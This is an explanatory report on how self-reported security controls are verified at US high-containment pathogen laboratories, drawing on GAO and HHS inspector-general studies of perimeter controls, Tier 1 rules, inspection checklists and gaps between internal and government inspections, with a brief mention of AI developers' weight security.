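# Verifying Self-Reported Security Controls in High-Containment Laboratories and at AI Developers

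## What high-containment laboratories must protect, and what it means to verify a control

Verifying a security control means checking whether an organization has actually put in place a measure it claims to have taken against theft, misuse or unauthorized access, and whether that measure works. A control can be equipment, such as a monitored door, or a rule, such as a limit on who may enter a room. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have been subject to a national system of such checks since 2003. They write their own security plans and inspect themselves every year, and government inspectors then visit to check some of their claims.

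This report also covers AI developers because some of them modelled their safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels. Like laboratories, developers report on their own security, including how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### The four biosafety levels

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and each adds work practices, protective equipment and building features to the level below. At level 1 (BSL-1), staff work on open benches with organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease of moderate severity, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any procedure that produces droplets. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in. Staff work in cabinets, behind two sets of doors, in rooms where the air flows inward. At BSL-4, staff wear air-supplied suits or reach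 into sealed cabinets through gloves, because the diseases are often fatal and many have no vaccine or treatment.

As Henderson explains in the trade magazine *Lab Manager*, laboratories determine the biosafety level through a risk assessment that considers the procedure and the quantity as well as the organism. A laboratory that grows large cultures of a bacterium may therefore need a higher level than one that tests a patient's swab for it.

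*High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, uses "high-containment" to mean laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Only 19 countries and Taiwan have level 4 laboratories, according to *Federal report*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease policy centre.

Biosafety levels carry little legal force. American laboratories take them from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health whose foreword describes it as advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* identifies only one federal regime with enforceable penalties for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, and that regime covers a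 fixed list of agents. A high-containment laboratory that grows tuberculosis bacteria at level 3 can fall outside the regime because those bacteria are not on the list.

### Accidents and theft

Biosafety means preventing accidents such as staff infections, leaks and contaminated waste, while biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. US rules require a separate written plan for each, though one event can threaten both. In June 2007, lightning cut power to the CDC's newest BSL-4 building for about an hour, according to GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008). This was a biosafety failure because the outage stopped the system that keeps germs from drifting out by holding the laboratory's air pressure below that outside. In a building with electric locks, the same outage could also cause a biosecurity failure if the doors did not stay shut. Laboratories with the most sensitive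 agents must now describe in advance how they will keep registered space secure when the power to such locks fails.

### Select agents and the programme that oversees them

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that US law restricts to registered holders because it could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The rules on agents that threaten human health are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which the government has amended many times since, and parallel rules cover animal and plant diseases. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. It also includes nucleic acids that someone could use to produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory may have to guard material that contains no living germ. Small amounts of toxin are exempt, up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin per investigator but only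 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin.

Some agents are also designated Tier 1 because they pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. They include smallpox virus, Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum neurotoxin. Holders of Tier 1 agents must meet additional security requirements.

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) registers and inspects the holders. Two offices run it jointly. The Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance belongs to the CDC, within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Division of Agricultural Select Agents and Toxins belongs to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, within the Department of Agriculture. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) still used both names in June 2026, but older documents call the CDC office the Division of Select Agents and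 Toxins (DSAT).

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) had 230 registered entities. The CDC office was the lead for 193 and the agricultural office for 37. An entity is a university, company, agency or other legal body, and as GAO notes, one registration may cover several laboratories. Of the 230, 119 were registered for Tier 1 agents, 181 were approved for work at level 3, and eight were approved for level 4. As of summer 2026, CDC's list of *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* had no later annual count. The number may well have changed, because in January 2025 the government removed *Brucella* bacteria from the select agent list, and entities under the CDC office had registered those agents most often. The same revision raised Nipah virus to Tier 1.

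Biosafety level is also a poor guide to what a thief might want. Of the 65 entities approved for level 2 work, 48 could handle Tier 1 agents at that level, while about half of the level 3 entities were not approved to handle them at level 3. Selecting sites for a security check by containment level alone would therefore miss many holders of Tier 1 agents.

### From registration to inspection

A laboratory must have a certificate of registration to possess, use or transfer a select agent, unless an exemption applies. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. FSAP reviews the application and inspects the site before issuing a certificate. Everyone who will have access must also pass a records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which the rules call a "security risk assessment".

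The site-specific risk assessment has a similar name but evaluates the laboratory site. It covers the threats the site faces, its vulnerabilities, and how bad the consequences would be if someone stole or released the agent. The laboratory must base its security plan on this assessment and give more dangerous agents more protection. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* describes a current assessment as the cornerstone of a good plan.

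The laboratory may carry out this assessment itself. GAO pointed out in 2008 that the rules did not specify who must perform it, and the current text still does not. If the assessment omits a threat, the plan will probably lack a control against it. The omission is hard to catch later because an inspector who compares the building with the plan will find that they match.

The plan must set out, among other things, how the laboratory controls access, keeps its inventory, protects its information systems and responds to a lost key or password. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory can meet several of the basic requirements with other measures if these give equal or greater security, and someone then has to judge whether they do. The requirements for Tier 1 agents are more specific and include at least three physical barriers between an intruder and the agent, and continuing assessment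 of whether staff remain suitable. The laboratory submits the plan when it registers and when it renews its registration. Each year, it reviews the plan and holds at least one drill or exercise to test it.

One person, the Responsible Official, answers for all of this. The laboratory chooses this official, subject to government approval, and the official must be physically present at the site, not just available by telephone or video. The official must ensure that someone inspects every registered space once a year, records the results, corrects any deficiency and documents the correction. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2019) lists four sections of the regulations that this internal inspection must include.

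The CDC office typically examines a laboratory's whole programme no more than once in three years, around the renewal of its registration, although it may look at particular aspects in between. In most years, then, only people who work for the laboratory check its full set of controls. For this reason, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) describes the internal inspections as a first line of defence.

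### Four questions about one door

Suppose a laboratory stores the anthrax bacterium in a room. Because the bacterium is a Tier 1 agent, an intrusion detection system must protect the room whenever nobody is in it, so the door has a sensor that sets off an alarm. Someone verifying this control can check whether it is planned on paper, whether it is present, whether it works when tested, and whether it keeps working between visits.

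A reader can answer the first question from the documents alone. The security plan should state that the door has a sensor, who watches the alarm panel, and whom that person calls. The laboratory's incident response plan must also describe what staff do if the alarm system fails. A good description proves little by itself, since a plan can describe a sensor that nobody has installed. A gap in the plan is more informative, because an alarm that no document mentions may have nobody assigned to answer it.

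Verifying that a control is present requires a visit. For a door sensor, someone has to stand at the door, see the sensor and trace its signal to a panel that a person watches. GAO did this kind of check when it surveyed the perimeters of the five US level 4 laboratories then in operation. It recorded whether each of 15 controls was present, and made clear that it had not tested whether they worked. Even a check for presence can still depend on self-reporting. GAO's staff did not carry out the assessment at night, so for the perimeter lighting they relied on what the laboratories' own security officials told them.

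For the third question, a tester opens the door without authorization and times the response. After the sensor triggers, the person at the panel has to interpret the signal and alert the guards or the police, who then have to get there. The Code of Federal Regulations requires Tier 1 laboratories either to have responders reach the first security barrier within 15 minutes of the alarm or to have barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until the responders arrive. If the police need 25 minutes and the barriers would hold for 10, the laboratory fails the test even though the sensor worked.

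The last question is whether a control works in use over time, which auditors call operating effectiveness. An inspector who tests the alarm on one day in a three-year cycle has seen it work on one day out of roughly 1,100. On the other days, a guard may have silenced it after a run of false alarms, or a software update may have cut its link to the panel. An inspector can't observe those days directly, so the evidence has to come from alarm logs, maintenance records and reports of past drills.

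The laboratory makes those records itself, so the inspector still relies on self-reporting, but has more to check than a bare assurance. The rules require laboratories to keep their records for three years, including the name, date and time for every entry into an area that contains select agents. An inspector can compare the entry record with the alarm log. If a scientist entered the empty room at two in the morning, the log should show that someone switched the alarm off just before. If the log shows nothing, either one of the records is wrong or the sensor wasn't working that night.

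### Who looks, and who can compel access

An answer to any of the four questions also depends on who gave it and on whether that person could insist on seeing the evidence. The table sets out the four kinds of check by these two factors.

| Kind of check | Who looks | Who can compel access | Example: the door alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | No outsider; the organization states that its controls are in place | Nobody | The laboratory states that the door has a working alarm |
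| Internal inspection | The Responsible Official, or people acting for that official | The Responsible Official, through authority inside the laboratory | Staff open the door, note what happens and file the result |
| Inspection | An outside body, on site | The outside body, usually by law | Government inspectors arrive, examine the alarm and copy its log |
| Audit | An independent party that checks claims against stated criteria | Usually nobody; access rests on a contract or on consent, unless a law grants it | An auditor samples a year of alarm records and concludes, with a stated level of confidence, whether the alarm worked |

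An internal inspection is more than an attestation because someone has to go and look. The law requires the inspection, and the government can read the results. But the inspectors are checking their own employer, and sometimes their own work, so an outsider who hears from a laboratory that its internal inspection went well should treat that as a self-report.

Inspection and audit differ in what they produce as well as in their powers. Inspectors record findings, or instances of possible non-compliance, which US documents call "observations" or "departures". If an inspection report contains no finding about the door, the alarm may have been in order, or the inspectors may not have checked it. An auditor, by contrast, has to name the criteria, state a conclusion and say how much confidence it deserves.

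FSAP inspectors may enter any registered site without notice and copy any record related to the regulated work, and a laboratory that does not meet the requirements can lose its registration. An auditor who works by consent cannot demand access or threaten the host's registration. If the host withholds the alarm log, the auditor can narrow the conclusion to what the remaining evidence supports, or decline to give one.

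## Choosing the list of controls to check against

An inspector or auditor can write one list of controls before visiting and apply it to every laboratory, or check whether each laboratory follows the security plan it has fitted to its own risks. Anyone who checks an AI developer faces the same choice.

### Fixed lists and site-specific plans

A fixed list makes sites comparable. If the list calls for a camera on every outside door, a visitor who knows nothing about the laboratory's research can count doors and cameras, and a reader can compare the result with another laboratory's. Because the list does not depend on how the laboratory sees its own risks, it can also expose a missing control when the laboratory's security plan omits the threat.

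A fixed list can demand controls that make little sense at a given site. A laboratory on the sixth floor of a city hospital cannot put an empty buffer zone between itself and the street. A remote laboratory may have room for a buffer zone and two fences and still be half an hour from the nearest police station. A laboratory's own security plan can deal with both cases by directing money to the risks at that site. However, an inspector who checks against the plan also accepts the judgement of the people at the laboratory who wrote it.

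US rules on select agents began by requiring, and still require, a written security plan "sufficient to safeguard" the agents against unauthorized access, theft, loss or release. The Department of Agriculture's parallel rule, *§ 121.11 Security* in the eCFR (the government's online Code of Federal Regulations), opens with the same requirement. This is a performance standard, because it sets the result and leaves the means to the laboratory. In 2008, the rules did not require any particular control around the outside of a laboratory building, even at biosafety level 4.

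### The GAO study of 2008

Between December 2007 and September 2008, GAO assessed the perimeters of the five BSL-4 laboratories then operating in the United States, using the same survey at each. Its staff also read the laboratories' risk assessments and security plans, reviewed the CDC's inspection reports, and discussed each site with its security personnel at the end of the visit. At HHS's request, GAO referred to the laboratories as A to E rather than by name.

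The survey focused on 15 controls meant to deter, detect, delay or deny intruders. An armed guard at the door deters them, a camera detects them, a fence delays them and visitor screening denies them entry. GAO considered the controls strongest in combination. If an alarm is linked to the cameras, an officer in a control room can immediately see where it went off.

The table lists the 15 controls, which laboratories had each one in 2008, and what had changed at the two weakest laboratories by the time GAO returned in early 2009.

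| Control | Had it in 2008 | Change at C or E by March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer or tiered perimeter boundary | A, B, D, E | None |
| Buffer zone against bomb blasts | A, B, D | E added it |
| Barriers to keep vehicles away | A, B, D | E added it |
| Loading docks outside the main building's footprint | A, B, D, E | C partly addressed it |
| No exterior windows with direct access to the laboratory | A, B, C, D | E frosted its window; GAO still saw a weakness |
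| Command and control centre | A, B, D | C added it |
| Cameras monitored from that centre | A, B, D | C in progress |
| Intrusion detection linked to the cameras | B, D | C in progress |
| Cameras on all exterior entrances | A, B, D | C added it |
| Perimeter lighting | A, B, C, D, E | None |
| Visible armed guards at all public entrances | A, B | C partly addressed it |
| Roving armed patrols | A, B, C, D | None |
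| X-ray and metal-detecting machines at entrances | A, B, D | None |
| Vehicle screening | A, B | None |
| Visitor screening | A, B, D, E | C added it |

Laboratory B had all 15 controls, A had 14 and D had 13, while E had 4 and C had 3. At C, GAO's staff saw a pedestrian enter the building through an unguarded loading dock. E had a window directly into the room where staff handled level 4 agents. An outside company monitored E's alarms remotely, with no camera link to show what had set one off.

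The CDC office had registered all five laboratories and approved the security plans of C and E, so on paper each had a plan sufficient to safeguard its agents.

GAO traced the difference to additional requirements that the three strong laboratories had to meet, set by the federal agencies that owned or controlled them. These laboratories had written the resulting controls into their security plans. Laboratory B, a military facility, maintained its fence and armed patrols to meet its owner's requirements. Security officials at Laboratories C and E told GAO that their managers had little incentive to improve because the laboratories already met the CDC's requirements, and some also blamed tight budgets.

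Five laboratories are too few to establish a cause, and an agency that demands armed guards may also pay for them. But federal ownership alone cannot explain the result, because the federal government owned only two of the five laboratories. At least one of the three strong ones was therefore privately owned or run by a university.

### What the count leaves out

GAO counted perimeter controls without testing them, so a score of 15 means only that GAO observed 15 controls. GAO did not assess security inside the laboratories, insider threats, cybersecurity or the effectiveness of staff training. An employee with a valid badge might carry a vial out in a pocket without setting off any of the 15 controls.

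The count also gives every control equal weight, so perimeter lighting counts as much as a command and control centre, which GAO called crucial to an integrated system. Some controls also depend on others. A laboratory without a control centre cannot have cameras monitored from it, so it loses two points for one missing room. These effects are too small to explain the gap between 13 and 4, but a gap of one or two points means little. A, with 14, lacked a link between its alarms and cameras, while D, with 13, lacked vehicle screening and armed guards at its entrances. A reader cannot tell from the scores which of the two would be easier to rob.

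Perimeter lighting was the only control that all five laboratories had, and the only one that GAO accepted on the word of laboratory officials. The laboratories may well have been properly lit, but a reader who skips the footnote will assume that GAO observed the lighting. If lighting were left off the list, Laboratory C would have 2 controls and Laboratory E would have 3, with none in common.

GAO was stricter with a later claim from A. Officials there reported that they had since installed an intrusion alarm and connected it to their cameras. GAO mentioned this in a footnote, said it had not verified the claim, and left the score at 14.

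### The health department's reply

In a letter that GAO printed with the study, HHS agreed that perimeter security is an important deterrent against theft. It attributed the differences to risk-based planning, arguing that the five sites had different buildings, locations and agents, and used and stored those agents differently. The rules deliberately set performance standards because a presidential order directs agencies to specify objectives rather than methods where feasible. HHS also pointed out that the perimeter was one part of a system with more than 20 security requirements, including locks on rooms and freezers, entry logs and inventories, none of which GAO had assessed.

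This defence is reasonable in principle, because a laboratory with strong controls around its freezers may need fewer at its gate. But to apply it to C and E, HHS had to show that they faced less risk than the others or that their inner controls made up for the weak perimeter. HHS showed neither in its letter and, as GAO noted, did not address specific weaknesses such as the open loading dock. An urban location does not explain the gap either, since GAO said that both B, with 15 controls, and C, with 3, were in urban areas.

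HHS also asked where the 15 controls came from, which experts GAO had consulted, and whether anyone had peer-reviewed the list. GAO replied that it had relied on its own expertise and on research into commonly accepted security principles, and that it had used the survey for similar assessments before. It described many of the controls as common sense.

This answer works better for some controls than for others. Few people would dispute that strangers should not be able to enter a building with a level 4 laboratory through its loading dock. It is less obvious that every such building needs an X-ray machine, or that an armed guard adds much where armed police are two minutes away. GAO gave a reason for each control in an appendix, but no source. A checker who records both a reason and a source for each control can defend the list item by item when a site objects.

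### The return visit in 2009

GAO reassessed Labs C and E between January and March 2009. Lab C had begun screening visitors, set up a control centre and covered all its exterior entrances with cameras. It would have 8 of the 15 controls after completing camera and alarm work that it planned to finish by the autumn. Lab E had increased its number of controls from 4 to 6.

The CDC had not required these changes. It had held a workshop and taken part in groups reviewing laboratory oversight, but GAO found no detailed plan for acting on the recommendation. For years, the regulator's approval had given the laboratories little reason to make the changes, but they made them within months of a public report that compared them with their peers. The timing suggests that the comparison prompted the changes, although GAO did not establish this.

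The return visit also showed a problem with yes-or-no scoring. C now had a guard at its main entrance around the clock, but the guard was unarmed because officials considered armed guards too expensive. It had also built gates at its loading dock, but the dock was still inside the building's footprint. GAO rated both controls "partially addressed", a grade its first survey did not have.

E's head of research operations disputed the list and several of the marks. One dispute was over the window, which GAO had said could provide direct access to the laboratory. The official replied that the window had bulletproof glass and bars, its lower edge was more than 7 feet 8 inches above the ground, and breaking the glass would set off an alarm. GAO then explained that the window had allowed "visual" access from a nearby roof. E had since frosted the glass, so GAO gave E credit for blocking the view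 but still considered the window a vulnerability because it was not blast-proof.

Each of these concerns may be valid, but they are different. A burglar needs a way in, a spy needs a line of sight, and a bomber needs weak glass. GAO and the official also disagreed about whether one armed supervisor on patrol counted as "armed guards". Definitions written before the first visit would have settled both disputes, or at least raised them before any laboratory's score depended on the answer.

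The visit gave another reason to use specific items. CDC inspection officials told GAO that their training and experience had been mainly in safety. An inspector with that background can reliably report whether every entrance has a camera, but deciding whether a perimeter is "sufficient" takes a security specialist, and the CDC was only then hiring a security officer.

### Whether the Tier 1 rules answered GAO

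GAO had recommended that the CDC require specific perimeter controls at all BSL-4 laboratories. In October 2011 the CDC published a proposed rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, with minimum security standards for holders of the most dangerous agents. GAO marked its recommendation "Closed – Implemented" based on this proposal.

CDC's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), created the Tier 1 category, and its security requirements took effect in April 2013. Tier 1 holders need three barriers, each of which must add to an intruder's delay. One barrier must have monitoring that detects anyone who gets around it, by day or night and in bad weather. The last barrier must admit only people with government approval to handle the agents. Intrusion detection must cover the registered space and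 areas that reasonably give access to it.

The proposal had also set a flat limit of 15 minutes for guards or police to respond. The CDC took this figure from Defense Department and Homeland Security standards for high-value assets and from its own analysis of laboratories' incident response plans since 2003. Commenters asked why it had chosen 15 minutes and whether a laboratory would be penalized if the local police arrived late. The CDC kept the target but let laboratories with slower responders use stronger barriers instead. The revised requirement allows for differences in risk and still gives inspectors a fixed number to measure against.

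These rules set a minimum where none had existed, but they differ from what GAO recommended because they apply to agents rather than to biosafety levels. In 2012 the CDC put the Ebola and Marburg viruses in Tier 1 but left out the other haemorrhagic fever viruses on the select agent list, although commenters argued that these were just as dangerous. So a level 4 laboratory that held only Lassa virus would have had no Tier 1 duties.

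The rules also don't require most of the perimeter controls. Of GAO's 15 items, only visitor and vehicle screening have clear counterparts in the rules, which require procedures based on the laboratory's own risk assessment. The intrusion detection system must protect registered space and the ways into it, but it need not be linked to cameras. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance gives seven examples of acceptable sets of three barriers, only one of which includes a perimeter fence. The others start at a card-key door to a building or floor.

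A laboratory with an open loading dock, like C in 2008, could meet the three-barrier rule even if strangers could still walk into the building from the dock. The guidance requires the laboratory to secure every access point of a barrier, so the building's front door would not count while the dock stood open. But the laboratory could instead count three card-key doors, one each to its floor, the room and the registered space, as in one of the guidance's examples.

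Smallpox is the exception. According to the eCFR, holders of the virus must have at least four barriers, including a perimeter fence, as well as security patrols, monitored cameras and a security operations centre staffed at all times. These requirements come close to GAO's list, but they apply only to smallpox. Foot-and-mouth disease virus and rinderpest virus also have additional security requirements.

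The CDC did not expect the Tier 1 rules to change much in practice. Some commenters wanted criteria that accounted for the type of work at each facility. The CDC replied that it generally agreed with their concerns but that holders of Tier 1 agents were already meeting the requirements. If that was true, the rules kept laboratories from falling below current practice but did not improve it.

The government last amended the security section of the rules in January 2017, and in August 2026 the wording on barriers and response times was still essentially that of 2012. The requirements now cover more laboratories, mainly because agents such as Nipah virus, in 2025, were added to Tier 1. No amendment to the section since 2012 has added the general perimeter controls that GAO asked for. GAO's label of "implemented" is therefore only loosely accurate, and anyone who relies on such a label should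 read the rule behind it.

### The inspectors' checklist

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* offers more than 30 downloadable checklists and describes them as the versions that inspectors already use. They cover subjects such as biosafety, training, records and security. Because the lists are public, honest laboratories can use them to find their own gaps, but any laboratory can also use them to prepare the documents that an inspector will ask for.

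The security checklist from the Federal Select Agent Program, in a version marked September 2023, has 54 rows. A heading has space for the entity's name, the inspection date, the buildings and rooms, and the inspectors. Each row then has five columns:

- "Section" gives the paragraph of the regulations.
- "Regulation Text" quotes that paragraph.
- "Observation" states what the inspector should find.
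- "Status" offers the answers No, Yes and N/A (not applicable).
- "Comments" is free space.

In nearly every row, the observation column repeats the regulation. For freezers, for example, both columns state that the laboratory must secure them against unauthorized access. Neither specifies whether the inspector should read the plan, look at the lock or pull the handle. One inspector could mark "Yes" after trying every freezer and another after reading a paragraph about freezers, and their forms would look the same unless they used the comments column. The form also has no option for "partly" or "not checked".

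Fourteen rows of the form contain the clause that lets a laboratory "implement measures to achieve an equivalent or greater level of security". These rows cover basic requirements, such as locked containers, escorts for cleaners and the separation of laboratory areas from public ones. Under the clause, a laboratory that already has a better control doesn't have to buy a lock that would add nothing. But the form has no field for describing the substitute, the evidence that it is as good, or the person who accepted it. A "Yes" may therefore mean either that the laboratory has the listed control or that an inspector judged a substitute good enough.

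The Tier 1 rows do not contain this clause. Their main alternative is for laboratories with slow responders. The regulation requires either a response time of no more than 15 minutes or barriers that delay intruders until responders arrive, but the checklist puts the two options in separate rows, each beginning "The entity must". A laboratory whose guards arrive in five minutes and whose barriers would hold for three complies through the first option. In the second row, an inspector could reasonably write "N/A", but one who reads that row alone might write "No". The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* keeps the "or", while the programme's security guidance states without qualification that the response time must not exceed 15 minutes. Anyone who builds a checklist from a regulation should check that it keeps the words linking the regulation's paragraphs.

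### Items that test a document and items that test a fact

Twenty of the 54 rows concern only what the security plan must contain or how the laboratory must design it, so an inspector can check them at a desk. Other rows concern the building, though a few that appear to do so actually require a document. The table sorts nine items by their wording.

| Checklist item | What the wording tests | What would settle it |
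|---|---|---|
| The plan covers lost keys, keycards and passwords | A document | Reading the plan |
| The plan isolates outside connections to security systems, or limits them to authorized users | A document | Reading the plan; a network test would establish the fact |
| The laboratory secures freezers and other containers | A fact | Trying the handles |
| Laboratory areas are separate from public areas | A fact | Walking in from the street |
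| Three barriers each add delay (Tier 1) | A fact | Walking every route to the agent, including emergency exits |
| Intrusion detection covers unoccupied registered space (Tier 1) | A fact | Setting off a sensor and watching the panel |
| Procedures maintain security when access controls lose power (Tier 1) | A document | Reading the procedures; cutting power to a lock would establish the fact |
| The laboratory has determined that responders arrive within 15 minutes (Tier 1) | A document | Reading the determination; a timed exercise would establish the fact |
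| The laboratory has documented its annual drill | A document about a fact | Reading the drill report and questioning people who took part |

The response-time item is easy to misread. The rule requires the laboratory to "determine" that responders will arrive in time, and the laboratory might base this on a letter from the local police, so an inspector could mark "Yes" even if nobody has ever timed the police.

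While writing the 2012 rule, the CDC made two items harder to verify by testing. One was back-up power, which the proposal had required. After comments, the CDC instead required back-up procedures, which may or may not include a power supply. An inspector can see a generator and ask someone to start it, but procedures can exist only on paper. The change was reasonable because a lock that stays shut without electricity needs no generator. The guidance has since restored part of the test by explaining that a door must not open from the outside when its power fails.

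The proposal had also required laboratories to ensure that people with access were "trustworthy". Commenters objected that this was subjective and hard to enforce, and the CDC agreed. The final rule instead requires each laboratory to assess a person's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. An inspector can verify that an assessment took place, but the record of it does not establish that the person is trustworthy.

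The checklist gives inspectors a limited way to record that a laboratory has a good security plan but doesn't follow it. One row covers the duty to "develop and implement" the plan, so an inspector who finds staff ignoring a procedure can record it there. Another covers whether the laboratory has carried out its suitability assessments as the plan describes. But the inspector has only one answer to cover the dozens of procedures in the rest of the plan.

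The current checklist covers insiders and cybersecurity, the two large subjects that GAO's survey omitted. It addresses insiders through the suitability rules and cybersecurity through rows on outside connections, malicious software and updates. Most of these rows test documents, probably because an employee's trustworthiness and a network's configuration are harder to observe than a camera. A checker who marks only visible controls will neglect both subjects, and one who accepts the written plan as proof will overestimate how well they are handled.

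### What makes a good control list

A good item describes something that two competent people would record the same way. "Adequate perimeter security" fails this test, and so does "no direct access through windows" unless the list defines "access". The wording should state what counts as present, what counts as partial, and what the checker must do to find out. "Camera images show the face of a person at each exterior entrance, by day and by night" leaves less room for disagreement than "camera coverage", and it makes clear that the checker must also test the cameras after dark.

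The list should also give the threat each item addresses. The checker can then group the items by route, such as an intruder from the street, an employee with a badge, or an attacker on the network that controls the locks. Grouping helps show when several failures all result from one missing control room. It also shows when a list has ten items for the fence and none for the employee. For each route, the checker should mark the items whose failure no other item can offset, so that a good score for lighting, for example, doesn't hide an open loading dock in an average.

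At least one item on every route should be hard to satisfy on paper alone. Documents still belong on the list, because a control that no plan mentions may lack an owner, a budget and a maintenance schedule. But each important document should be paired with a physical check in the building. If the plan describes how staff cancel lost keycards, the checker can choose three cards from the log of lost cards and try them at the door. Even if the laboratory knows about this test in advance, it can pass only by cancelling the cards. The checker should also record whether each answer rests on a test, an observation, a document or someone's word. GAO did this for perimeter lighting in a footnote, and adding a column to the list would do it for every item.

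Finally, the list should accept justified substitutes, since a rigid list will fail sites that are secure in an unusual way and push them to buy equipment just to pass. The site should name the threat, describe the substitute and supply evidence that it works at least as well, and someone outside the site should decide whether to accept it. In the case of E's window, the head of research operations told GAO that security experts had found no threat, but he provided no evidence of their opinion. Under this rule, E would have had to produce it. A separate answer for "met by a substitute" would let later readers find such decisions and re-examine them when the building, the agents or the threat changes.

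## How far laboratories' own reports differ from what inspectors find

A laboratory's internal inspection and the government's inspection cover the same rooms under the same rules, so their results are comparable. The HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits the health department and its agencies, compared them for 2015. On average, laboratories recorded problems under about one of the ten sections of the rules that an internal inspection had to cover, while CDC inspectors recorded problems under about five at the same laboratories.

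### How the comparison worked

HHS OIG started with the 233 entities that were on the select agent register throughout 2013 to 2015, of which 75 had a full renewal inspection in 2015. It chose 22 of the 75 to get a mix of sizes, owners and compliance histories. One had since left the programme and could not answer, which left 21. Each entity counts as one laboratory below, although the average entity in the sample had seven laboratories, compared with four among the 233. Because the sample was not random, its results describe only these 21 entities and cannot give a national rate.

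In spring 2017, HHS OIG surveyed the laboratories about their internal inspections and asked each for the paperwork from the one closest in date to its 2015 government inspection. It then compared the problems each laboratory reported finding with those in the government's database. It also surveyed 24 of the 29 inspectors who had carried out the government inspections. The other five had left the CDC office.

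The comparison is by section of the rules because laboratories count individual problems differently. One laboratory might record a fault that occurs in three rooms as one problem, while another might record it as three. Comparing by section ignores the number and severity of problems, so if a laboratory recorded one trivial security fault and the inspectors recorded nine serious ones, both count as having found a problem under Security.

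HHS OIG did not verify that the laboratories' documents were accurate or complete. The gap between laboratories' own reports and inspectors' findings would look smaller than it was if a laboratory tidied its records before sending them, and larger if it fixed faults on the spot without recording them.

### What each side found

Eighteen of the 21 laboratories said they had inspected every registered space in all three years. One had skipped 2015 because of holiday schedules. Another had inspected only its storage room in 2013, leaving out two laboratories where staff used the agents. The third had made no internal inspections because, it said, its former Responsible Official had not understood the job. CDC inspectors recorded 55 problems there in a single visit.

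The table covers the 20 laboratories that did at least one internal inspection. It shows how many had paperwork covering each section of the rules, how many found a problem themselves, and how many had a problem found by outside inspectors.

| Section of the rules | Laboratory's paperwork covered it | CDC inspectors found a problem | Laboratory found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 20 | 19 | 10 |
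| Security | 17 | 18 | 3 |
| Training | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| Records | 14 | 17 | 2 |
| Incident response | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Responsible Official | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Restricting access | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Transfers | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Restricted experiments | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Notification of theft, loss or release | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CDC inspectors found problems at all 20 laboratories, while nine of the laboratories had found none themselves. In total, the inspectors recorded 100 problems and the laboratories recorded 17. No laboratory recorded a problem under a section where the inspectors recorded none, so the laboratories had caught 17 of the 100.

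That last result holds only for whole sections, which are broad. The security section, for example, covers everything from freezer locks to software updates. HHS OIG also published the counts by subsection. In those counts, the laboratories' internal inspections recorded 23 problems, nine of which had no counterpart in the inspectors' results. Two of the nine concerned security, one under the rules on inventory audits and the other under the rules on the yearly review and drill. The laboratories may have fixed these problems before the inspectors came.

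Within Security, the widest gap was in the required contents of the written security plan. Inspectors found problems with these at 16 laboratories, and only one laboratory had found any itself. For the additional Tier 1 requirements, inspectors found problems at nine laboratories, and one laboratory had found any itself.

### Whether timing or scope explains the gap

Six of the 20 laboratories inspected themselves after the government did, an average of 6.7 months later. They may have found little because they had already fixed what the government's inspectors pointed out. The other 14 inspected themselves before the government did, an average of 3.3 months earlier and in one case only 13 days earlier. New faults can arise in three months, for instance when someone leaves with a key, but a plan that lacked a required procedure when the government inspected had probably lacked it three months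 earlier.

Scope is the other innocent explanation, since a laboratory cannot find problems in a section it does not examine. No laboratory's paperwork covered all ten sections, and two covered only two. (HHS OIG gives an average of five, although its own table of counts works out at six.)

Government inspectors found security problems at 15 laboratories that had recorded none. Three laboratories had no paperwork on security, and six inspected themselves after the inspectors' visit. The published counts do not show how many of these nine were among the 15. Even if all nine were, at least six other laboratories examined their own security and recorded no problem before an inspector found one.

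Across all ten sections, inspectors found a problem that the laboratory did not in 83 cases. At most 38 of these can have been in sections that the laboratory's paperwork left out, so wider internal inspections would have closed less than half of the gap, even if they had caught everything in the added sections.

Most laboratories also had the right questions to ask. By 2015, 16 of the 20 were using government checklists, alone or with their own forms. The government's checklists covered eight of the ten sections, including Security.

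### What inspectors find across the whole programme

The government's results for the 20 laboratories were not unusual. HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) covers all 275 entities that the CDC office oversaw at any time from 2013 through 2015. In 500 inspections, CDC inspectors recorded 8,111 findings, of which 2,369, or 29%, concerned security, more than any other category except biosafety. Every entity had at least two findings over the three years, and the median was 22. A laboratory that reports clean internal inspections year after year is therefore claiming a better record than CDC inspectors found at any of the 275 entities.

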